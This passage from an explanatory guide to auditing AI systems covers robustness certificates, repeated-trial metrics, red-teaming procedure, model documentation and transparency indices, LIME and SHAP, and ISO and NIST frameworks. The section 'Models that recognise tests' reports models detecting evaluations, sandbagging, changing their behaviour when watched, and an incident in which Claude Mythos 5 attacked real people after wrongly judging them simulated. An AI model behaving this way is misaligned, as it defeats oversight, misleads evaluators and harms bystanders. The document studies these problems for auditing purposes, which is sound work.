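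A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change up to a stated size alters the answer. It gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, while a search for damaging changes gives an upper limit. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, a search finds a damaging change for 200 of those, and certificates cover another 450. Robust accuracy on these images is then between 45% and 70%, so a vendor that reports only the 70% is reporting the best case.

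### A certificate worked through

Randomised smoothing is one of the few certification methods that work with large networks, because it treats the model as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the version below in 2019.

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the model on every copy. The most common answer, A, becomes the output of the "smoothed" model.
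3. Estimate pA, a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets answer A, and pB, an upper bound on the probability for the runner-up, B.
4. Calculate the radius within which the smoothed answer cannot change:

**R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))**

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

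The formula works because a small change to the input only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. If the input moves by a distance d, the probability of A can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), and the probability of B can rise no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). A remains the most common answer as long as the first bound exceeds the second. Setting the two bounds equal and solving for d gives R. In the example, both bounds reach 0.5 when d is 0.64, and the guarantee no longer holds beyond that distance.

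More noise can increase or reduce the radius. Doubling σ to 1 would double R if pA and pB stayed the same, but noisier copies are harder to classify. If pA fell to 0.7 and pB rose to 0.3, R would shrink to about 0.52. The auditor also has to estimate the probabilities from a finite number of copies. If 900 of 1,000 copies get answer A, a cautious lower bound for pA is about 0.88 rather than 0.9, which lowers the radius in the original example to about 0.6.

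If each number in the image runs from 0 to 1, an adversary limited to a distance of 0.64 could change one number by 0.64 or all 150,528 numbers by about 0.0017 each. The smaller change is less than half of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Rotating the image, cropping it differently or using a new camera usually changes it by more than that distance, and the certificate does not cover changes that large.

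The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model, so a company that certifies that model and then deploys the original to save computing time has no certificate for what it sells. It covers one input at a time, so each applicant's photograph needs its own calculation. It guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a model that reliably mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can have a large radius. The approach is awkward for text, because CVs have no natural straight-line distance between them and changing one word, such as "not", can rightly change the answer. Researchers have adapted certificates to limited edits such as word substitutions, but an auditor of a language model will mostly have to rely on testing.

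### The same question twice

Language models' output is often partly random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Testing a model only once on each benchmark question can miss this. If a model has a 95% chance of success on each try and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding ten times in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Two measures separate the best a model can do from what a user can count on. For k independent tries with success probability p:

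- pass@k, the chance of at least one success, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.
- pass^k, the chance that every try succeeds, is pᵏ.

If each of four independent tries has a 95% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@4) is above 99.99%, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is about 81%. Pass@4 matters to a researcher who can check the results and keep the best one, but an insurer that runs a tool unattended cares about pass^4.

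The 60% figure holds only if the tries are independent, which an auditor shouldn't assume. A model could score 95% by always getting the same 95 questions in a hundred right and missing the other five. Its ten-try score would then still be 95%, and the insurer could route the five bad cases to a person. Both models have the same single-try score, so the auditor has to repeat the questions to tell them apart.

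Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, did this with questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The Google team first sorted 500 trial prompts, many from social media posts about silly mistakes by AI models, into 23 basic skills. They then wrote new "seed" questions for each skill. A seed had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise and startling for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to miss it at least once in four tries. The finished test covers 20 of the skills with 544 prompts, some text and some with images, in families of one seed and three close variants.

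The team ran 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try and solved every prompt at least once in four tries (the "ceiling"). But when a family of variants counted only if the model got every variant right on every run (the "floor"), they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the leader as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between ceiling and floor ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

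Each family has sixteen answers, from four prompts run four times each. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all sixteen right in only about 61% of families. The top five models did much better, so their errors probably cluster on particular questions. The breakdown by skill also suggests this, since visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. More reasoning time also helped much less with visual perception than with text. This is fairly good news for an auditor, because clustered errors are easier to find and guard against than scattered ones.

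These scores don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept questions that a model had already failed, and they tested single questions, not long tasks in which a model uses other software. The design is more useful to an auditor than the scores, because the auditor can use it to write families of prompts based on the tasks a particular customer needs done.

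There are no correct scores to check the insurer's tool against, but the consultants could still submit each CV ten times and measure how much its scores vary. Suppose one applicant's scores average 71, with a standard deviation of 2. The average is above the cut-off of 70, but the score will fall below it about 31% of the time, and the applicant will then miss an interview by chance.

### Red-teaming as an audit procedure

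Red-teaming extends the search for failures from small numerical changes to anything a determined person might try. The testers improvise, so an auditor has to structure their work for anyone to rely on it.

Before testing starts, the auditor and the auditee (the organisation under audit) agree which version of the system to test, what counts as a failure and how to rate its severity. They also decide what kind of attacker the testers will imitate, since a curious teenager and a well-funded criminal have different skills and amounts of time. For the CV tool, the testers might play dishonest applicants who try to raise a score without adding any qualifications. The insurer could count an attempt as successful if a recruiter who read both versions of the CV would see no reason for the higher score.

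The testers log every attempt, including those that don't make the system fail. Someone else then tries to reproduce each reported failure to rule out flukes and misunderstandings. After the developer makes repairs, the testers retry the original cases along with new variants, because a repair may fix only the exact case in the report. The developer gets the full details, while the public report can describe the type and severity of each failure without explaining how to cause it.

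A pass-or-fail result is of little use when skilled testers can nearly always break the system. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. But the time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. Reporting this time lets readers compare systems that would all have failed a pass-or-fail test. The time still depends on who the testers were and what they knew, and a new technique could sharply reduce it without any change to the model.

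When two teams test a system separately, the overlap between their findings can give a rough estimate of how many problems both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 distinct problems, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so it may have found about half of all the problems, which would put the total near 20. The teams found 16 between them, leaving about four. This is probably an underestimate, because both teams tend to find the easy problems. If the lists had hardly overlapped, the auditor would have good reason to keep looking.

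### Models that recognise tests

All of these methods assume that a system treats a test like any other input, which auditors can't take for granted with recent language models. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien uses that term for a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. O'Brien writes that a model might use this ability to underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or to appear safer and more cooperative than it is in ordinary use.

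Models now very often consider whether they are being tested. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test by AISI (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI, 2026). According to a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, that the evaluators were reading it. Chinese models can also recognise tests, according to work by the Singapore laboratory Neo Research reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

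A model can suspect, or even be sure, that it is being tested and still behave exactly as it otherwise would, so the 96% does not measure how often the model's behaviour changed. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this unchanged behaviour evaluation invariance and argues that it matters more than test awareness to anyone relying on the results. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 linked signs of test awareness inside the model to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

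Experiments disagree on whether models behave better or worse when they know they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that suppressing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it, which would make models look too safe in tests. In a small and tentative experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added a line to a task that tempted models to cheat, describing it as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%.

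However, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found that tests made models look worse. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did better in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. This may explain part of the disagreement, because peralice's added line also revealed what the benchmark measured. An auditor therefore can't mark every result down by a fixed amount.

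A pass may lose most of its value as evidence if the model can recognise the test. Suppose an auditor puts the chance that a model would behave dangerously in use at 10%, and a safe model passes the test 99% of the time. If a dangerous model can't recognise the test and passes 20% of the time, a pass lowers the auditor's estimate to about 2%. If it can recognise the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to 9.6%. Repeating the test doesn't solve this, because more runs only measure the model's behaviour under test more precisely.

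With the same numbers, a failed test still raises the suspicion from 10% to about 36%, even if dangerous models usually recognise the test. An incident in July 2026 also supports taking failures seriously. During one of AISI's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

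One response is to make tests harder to recognise. AISI has built a tool that imitates the settings in which people use a model, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) checked whether four models could tell such tests from deployment. Auditors can also borrow the paired design from hiring audits and run the same task with and without a cue that reveals its purpose. Any difference in the results measures some of the effect of recognising a test, but finding no difference doesn't rule that effect out, because the model may have recognised both versions. Comparing tests with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, avoids that problem but requires the company's data.

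Searching a model's written reasoning for mentions of a test is less reliable than it seems, because the model may not write down everything it works out. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out any working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take the student about six minutes. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to models' internals.

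## Trustworthiness as measured performance: testing transparency and explanations

People use "transparency" for two kinds of request, and an auditor needs different evidence for each. A regulator who asks what data the vendor trained the CV tool on wants to know about the system, so the auditor checks documents, which may be incomplete or wrong. A rejected applicant who asks the insurer why the tool gave her a 66 wants to know about one decision. The auditor then has to check an explanation, meaning a claim about what made the model produce a particular output, and such a claim can be clear and plausible but false.

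Courses and audits often treat transparency and explanation as the same thing. The University of Michigan, Dearborn course has a week on "Transparency and Interpretability", but all three of its readings are about explaining models or building models that need no explaining, and none is about documentation. An auditor who makes the same mistake could pass a vendor on transparency because it publishes thorough documents, even though nobody at the company can say why the tool rejected anyone.

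### Model cards and datasheets

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with every trained model, and suggested nine sections for it. The right-hand column shows what the CV tool's vendor might put in each section.

| Section | Contents | For the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, contact | The language model underneath |
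| Intended use | Intended uses and users, uses out of scope | Claims handlers, not managers |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect performance | Sex, career breaks, CV layout |
| Metrics | Performance measures and decision thresholds | Impact ratio at a cut-off of 70 |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets and the reasons for choosing them | Past applications, by year |
| Training data | The same for training, or a minimal summary | Source of the "good hire" labels |
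| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations | Selection rates for each group |
| Ethical considerations | Risks and sensitive data | Use of health information in CVs |
| Caveats and recommendations | Known gaps | No data on disability |

The quantitative analyses are probably the most useful part for an auditor. Mitchell and colleagues wanted results for combinations of groups as well as for single groups. They cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, which had hired many women and many Black people but left no jobs for Black women. The proposal is more lenient about training data. Developers can give a minimal summary and need not reveal proprietary methods.

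In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed a similar document for data. Its questions cover seven topics, which are motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Examples include whether the data are a representative sample, how much the data collectors were paid, and whether the people in the data consented. Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to write the answers by hand because doing so should make them reconsider what they are collecting. They also warn that a datasheet is not "verification or proof of a dataset's composition", so an auditor should treat it as a list of claims to check.

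Developers fill in some parts of model cards much more often than others. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, about 60% covered out-of-scope uses, and only about 20% covered interpretability. Even these figures may be too favorable, since *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that counting filled-in fields can overestimate the quality of documentation.

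Model cards from the largest developers have the opposite problem of being too long. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a site that compares 28 recent cards, lists the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words, or more than 50 pages. The extra material may well help specialists, but an insurer choosing a model would struggle to find the few facts it needs.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

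A foundation model is a large general model that other companies adapt to their own purposes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of such models on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose.

| Domain | Indicators | Example | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream (resources) | 34 | Energy used in the final training run | 9.2 (27%) |
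| Model | 30 | Overlap between training and test data | 13.8 (46%) |
| Downstream (use) | 36 | How often the developer enforces its usage policy | 17.8 (49%) |

Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the team compiled reports for the other six from public information. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised their totals by almost ten points on average.

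The final average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to businesses, whose own liability gives them a reason to ask questions. OpenAI scored 35, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The scores apply to each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, so they don't reliably describe the documentation for today's models.

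Some of the gaps matter directly to auditors. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so an outsider can't tell how far a high score reflects questions that the model had already seen. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points at all for basic information about the model. (Published bias audits of hiring tools have gaps of their own.)

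The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Much of the fall in 2025 comes from changes to the index. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several of the others stricter. For instance, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, and now has to list the ones it specifically trained for. The team also scored four companies for the first time, and those four averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, roughly halving the fall.

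But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%.

The index measures disclosure rather than good conduct. A company can earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information, as long as it names whoever has it. That rule is reasonable for a transparency index, but it means buyers shouldn't read IBM's score of 95 as a safety rating.

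### LIME, step by step

None of these documents would tell the rejected applicant why she got a 66. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to answer questions like hers. It needs only black-box access. To explain the score of one CV, an auditor would:

1. Split the CV into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or job entries.
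2. Make several thousand copies, each with a random selection of parts missing.
3. Submit every copy to the model and record its score.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, **exp(−D²/σ²)**. The auditor chooses σ, which sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Find the weighted sum of a few parts that best predicts the scores, counting errors on the heavily weighted copies most.
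6. Report the coefficients in that sum as the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a model that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The model classified 94% of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. Measuring accuracy did not reveal the problem, presumably because the test posts had the same pattern.

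LIME's simple sum can be right only if the model behaves roughly like a simple sum near the case being explained. If the model reacts to combinations of features, no set of coefficients will describe it fully. The copies can also be unrealistic. Recruiters don't receive CVs with half the words missing, so auditors may not learn much about real applicants from the model's response to one.

### Shapley values, step by step

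In game theory, the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members according to what each one adds. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it to divide a model's output among its features and called the result SHAP. Suppose a lender's model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan:

| What the model knows | Probability |
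|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.30 |
| Income only | 0.50 |
| Age only | 0.40 |
| Income and age | 0.80 |

If the model receives income first, income adds 0.20 and age then adds 0.30. If it receives age first, age adds 0.10 and income then adds 0.40. Each feature's credit is its average over the two orders, which is (0.20 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.30 for income and (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20 for age. Together with the starting value of 0.30, the credits add up to 0.80.

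For M features, the credit for feature i is:

**φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]**

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is what i adds to S. With two features, the share is one half for both possible sets.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that add up credits in this way, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the credits sum to the model's output, an absent feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every combination of other features.

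The proof is sound but easy to overinterpret. The 0.30 for income is not the effect of any change an applicant could make. Removing her income from the model's inputs would lower the probability from 0.80 to 0.40. Half of that 0.40 drop comes from losing a bonus of 0.20 that appears only when the model has both features, and the Shapley method splits this bonus equally between them.

LIME would divide the credit differently. Suppose an auditor submits the same four combinations, giving half weight to those with one feature missing and quarter weight to the one with neither. In the best-fitting sum, income gets a credit of 0.33 and age gets 0.23. If the weights are a tenth and a hundredth instead, the credits are about 0.38 and 0.28. An auditor could defend any of these answers, so a report should give the method and its settings along with the answer.

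Someone also has to decide what "not knowing" income means, because most models can't run with a blank. The usual approach is to fill in other people's values and average the results, which treats the features as independent. The model may then score a 19-year-old with a senior manager's salary. Calculating exact values is also impractical for models with many features, since 47 features form about 140 trillion sets. SHAP software therefore usually samples the sets or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

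### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if the features it names are the ones the model relied on. The most common check is a deletion test, in which the auditor neutralises the features ranked highest in the explanation and measures how much the output changes. The auditor compares this change with the change from neutralising features chosen at random.

Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models to predict whether medical supplies would travel by air or by land and sea. They had 5,964 shipment records with 47 features. For each model, they replaced the five features that SHAP or LIME ranked highest with average values. The predicted probabilities moved by an average of 18.3 percentage points with SHAP's ranking and 16.3 with LIME's, but only 4.7 when the features were chosen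 at random. Most of the features were yes-or-no, so their averages were values that no real shipment could have. When they used values from real shipments instead, the features chosen by SHAP and LIME still moved the predictions more than random ones did.

This is good evidence that both methods find features that matter, though beating random choice is easy when most of the 47 features barely affect any of the models. The test also used one ranking for each model as a whole, so a method could pass it and still give the wrong reasons for a particular shipment, which is the kind of error that would affect a rejected applicant.

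A deletion test can be almost impossible to interpret without a comparison with removing random features. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports a fidelity score of about 0.62 for one type of model, whether the test removed the top three features or 82 of them. The top three may have had nearly all the influence on the model's predictions, or the test may have been unable to tell important features from unimportant ones.

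Faithfulness tests can also disagree with each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes comprehensiveness, which is how much the output drops when the top features are removed, from sufficiency, which is how much it drops when only those features are kept. In the loan example, income scores 0.40 on comprehensiveness and 0.30 on sufficiency. The insertion test starts with every feature masked and restores them in order of importance. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), SHAP did worse on this test, on average, than a random order. An audit report that says explanations passed a faithfulness test therefore means little unless it names the test.

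### Stability, agreement and usefulness

If the insurer retrains its tool every month on similar data, applicants should not get a new set of reasons each time. Balfaqih and Arief tested this consistency by training each model 20 times on different random portions of the data and comparing the lists of top five features. They scored each pair of lists by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on either, so two lists with four features in common score 0.67. Two models built from decision trees averaged 0.80 and 0.76. A small neural network averaged 0.38, so two of its lists typically shared only two or three features.

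Different models agreed only slightly more than that, averaging 0.44, even though their accuracy differed by at most 3.5 percentage points. Two models can reach similar accuracy by relying on different features, so the disagreement isn't necessarily a fault in the explanations. But it means a lender could change the reasons it gives applicants by switching to an equally accurate model.

Disagreement between methods about the same model is harder to excuse. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared four methods on neural networks that detect attacks on computer systems. For each method, it correlated the credit given to a feature with the change in output when that feature was neutralised. Averaged over four datasets, the correlation was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.28 for LIME, so the two can't have been giving the same explanations.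 After a change in how LIME generated its nearby examples, its correlation fell to −0.07, so its credits no longer indicated which features mattered. The overlap between repeated LIME runs on the same case also fell, from 0.63 to 0.46.

An explanation could pass all of these tests and still not help anyone make a better decision. To test whether LIME's explanations did, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, and 10 trusted the model. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions, only 3 did.

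This result is encouraging but limited. The students had all studied machine learning, the flaw was obvious once they saw LIME's explanations, and the experiment didn't check whether explanations also made people distrust good models. For the CV tool, a better test would randomly assign recruiters to see scores with or without explanations, and include some scores known to be wrong. If the explanations are useful, recruiters who see them should overrule more of the wrong scores but no more of the right ones.

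All of this assumes an honest developer, and a dishonest one can design a model so that its explanations mislead an auditor.

### Whether a language model's stated reasons are the real ones

A language model can write out its reasons, but these may not be true, so LIME and SHAP may still be needed. The insurer's tool could add two sentences of justification to every score. Their accuracy matters because recruiters would probably find them more convincing than a table of coefficients.

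In one test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a suggestion that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint. According to the review of earlier work in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, mentioned such hints less than 20% of the time. Other studies in that review found reasoning models more faithful than ordinary language models, though still far from perfect.

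Other tests interfere with the model's written reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several: asking for the answer with no reasoning, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing the steps, and replacing them with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same with filler, it didn't depend on the written steps. An unchanged answer after an inserted mistake is weaker evidence of this, because the model may have corrected the mistake.

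Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to an auditor. A 2025 post from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that such reasoning may be highly informative (cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, 2026). This is most plausible for hard problems, where a model may need the written steps to reach the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also links the influence of written reasoning to the difficulty of the task. In the insurer's case, scoring a CV is probably easy for a current model, so the justification may have little to do with the score.

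The consultants can check this without seeing inside the model. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test that changes the factor given as decisive in a model's explanation and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. If the tool's stated reason for a low score is a lack of customer-service experience, the consultants can add that experience to a copy of the CV and resubmit it. Adding a career break lowered scores by six points on average, so they could also count how many of the written justifications mention the break. If hardly any do, the insurer should not give those justifications to applicants as the reasons for its decisions.

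### Interpretable models and internal access

Defenders of measurement have two replies to these problems. The first is that developers should use models simple enough to need no separate explanation, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for high-stakes decisions in another of the Dearborn readings. In a points system or a short weighted sum, anyone can see exactly how each feature affects the result, so the auditor has no separate explanation to test for faithfulness.

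The freight study gives an idea of how much accuracy a simpler model loses. Logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the best model, a collection of 300 decision trees. The simpler model therefore made 25 more errors per thousand shipments. Always guessing "air" would have been right 75.8% of the time, so the simpler model lost nearly a quarter of the best model's improvement over guessing. Many lenders and employers might accept that loss in return for reasons they can defend, although its size will differ from task to task.

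But a simple model can be easy to understand and still describe the world poorly. The logistic regression relied heavily on destination country, while the more accurate tree models relied more on weight, quantity and price. Simple models also become harder to understand as they gain features. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can follow a weighted sum with hundreds of terms, even if every weight is visible.

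A simple model also probably couldn't read a CV. The vendor could have a language model extract facts, such as years of experience, and then apply a published points system to them. The auditor could inspect the points system but not how the model extracted the facts, and a model that overlooked experience in unusually formatted CVs would bring back the original problem. But the auditor could compare the extracted facts with the CV, which is much easier than judging whether a score of 66 was deserved.

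The second reply is that auditors with white-box access can look for the real reasons inside the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested one version of this idea by applying SHAP and other methods to internal features that a tool called a sparse autoencoder had extracted from a language model's activity. The test used 100 pairs of texts that differed by one small known edit, so the researchers knew which features a good method should pick out. They scored each method by how often it ranked an affected feature above an unaffected one, where 0.5 is chance. The methods scored between 0.50 and 0.52 when the edit removed text, and the best scored 0.79 when it inserted text.

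The failure may be partly due to the test, since the researchers' measure of the model's behaviour moved in the right direction for only 77% of the removals. Better methods may also come along. For now, an auditor who examines a language model's internals still has to interpret them, and needs to test that interpretation as carefully as an explanation produced from outside the model.

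## Trustworthiness as sound management: what professional auditors learn

Every test described so far covers only one version of a system. The vendor of the insurer's CV tool may replace that version within a week, by retraining it or moving to a newer language model. No outsider can test a version that doesn't exist yet, so professional auditors concentrate on the vendor. If its staff reliably find and fix faults, they will probably catch faults in later versions too.

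Suppose the vendor releases an update every week, and each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious bias. Even if auditors find the tool fair in January, the chance that at least one biased version reaches customers over the next year is 1 − 0.98⁵², or about 65%. If the vendor checks every update before release and catches nine biased versions in ten, the chance falls to about 10%. Evidence that the check works would be more useful to the insurer than a thorough test of the January version.

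The argument is stronger still for large organisations. A bank may run hundreds of models, far more than an auditor could test, but they may all go through the same approval procedure. And some of the EU's seven requirements, such as accountability and data governance, are largely about how people in an organisation behave, so the organisation's records are more direct evidence than any test of a model.

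All of this depends on the vendor's check working, which a written policy doesn't establish. Much of what professional auditors learn is how to find out whether people follow such policies.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews by which an organisation controls its work on AI. Its seven clauses of requirements follow the same layout as ISO's standards for quality and information security.

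| Clause | What the organisation must do | What the CV tool's vendor might show an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide what the management system covers | A scope statement that names the CV tool |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | A policy signed by the chief executive |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and effects on people, and choose controls | An assessment of how the tool could harm applicants |
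| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documents | Training records for the people who test for bias |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments | Test reports for each release |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit internally, review at the top | Minutes of a meeting that discussed failed tests |
| 10. Improvement | Correct faults and their causes | A log of complaints and what changed afterwards |

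An annex lists 38 controls, which are specific measures meant to prevent or catch a failure. An organisation doesn't have to adopt them all, but it writes a "statement of applicability" that gives its reasons for including or excluding each one. It helps auditors to read this statement early, because a vendor can use it to leave out an inconvenient control.

One of the 38 controls requires the organisation to document how it checks that an AI system works as intended and which criteria it uses. The standard doesn't specify the criteria, so a vendor that tests for an impact ratio of 0.8 and one that tests for 0.7 could both meet this requirement.

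### ISO/IEC 42006 and the certifiers

ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone. Separate organisations called certification bodies do that, and the company that wants the certificate chooses one and pays it. ISO/IEC 42006, from July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on an older standard for certifiers of every kind of management system, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which contains most of the procedure:

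1. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for a full audit.
2. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe.
3. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate.
4. The certificate lasts three years, and the auditors return at least once a year in between.

A certification body may not advise a client on how to build a management system that it will later certify. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, including what auditors must know about the technology and how to calculate audit time. National accreditation bodies check the certification bodies, so a buyer can ask whether a certificate's issuer is accredited specifically for AI management systems.

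### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is free and voluntary, and NIST offers no certificate for following it. Its core has four functions:

- Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture, and supports the other three.
- Map establishes what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect.
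- Measure covers testing and tracking the risks, with numbers or without.
- Manage covers what to do about the risks, including whether to go ahead with the system at all.

NIST divides these functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of them worded as outcomes. One outcome under Measure is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. Another is that independent assessors, or in-house experts who didn't build the system, take part in regular assessments.

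An auditor must turn wording this general into criteria before testing against it. "Documented the results" might become "a dated report for every release, with selection rates by sex". A second auditor could reasonably require only one report a year. NIST also lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate. An auditor who reports that a company "follows the NIST framework" should therefore state both the criteria and the risk tolerance.

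### An internal audit before launch

Raji, Smart and colleagues proposed a different kind of process in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). A company's own auditors examine one system before it launches. de Weert (2024), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework*, a thesis from an internship at the accounting firm KPMG, summarises the five stages:

1. Scoping. The auditors decide what to audit, why, and against which principles.
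2. Mapping. They identify the people inside the company whose cooperation they need, and review what it already measures.
3. Artefact collection. They gather the system's documents against a checklist.
4. Testing. They test the system against the chosen principles.
5. Reflection. They compare the results with the ethical expectations from the first stage, update the risk analysis and agree with the engineers on what to fix.

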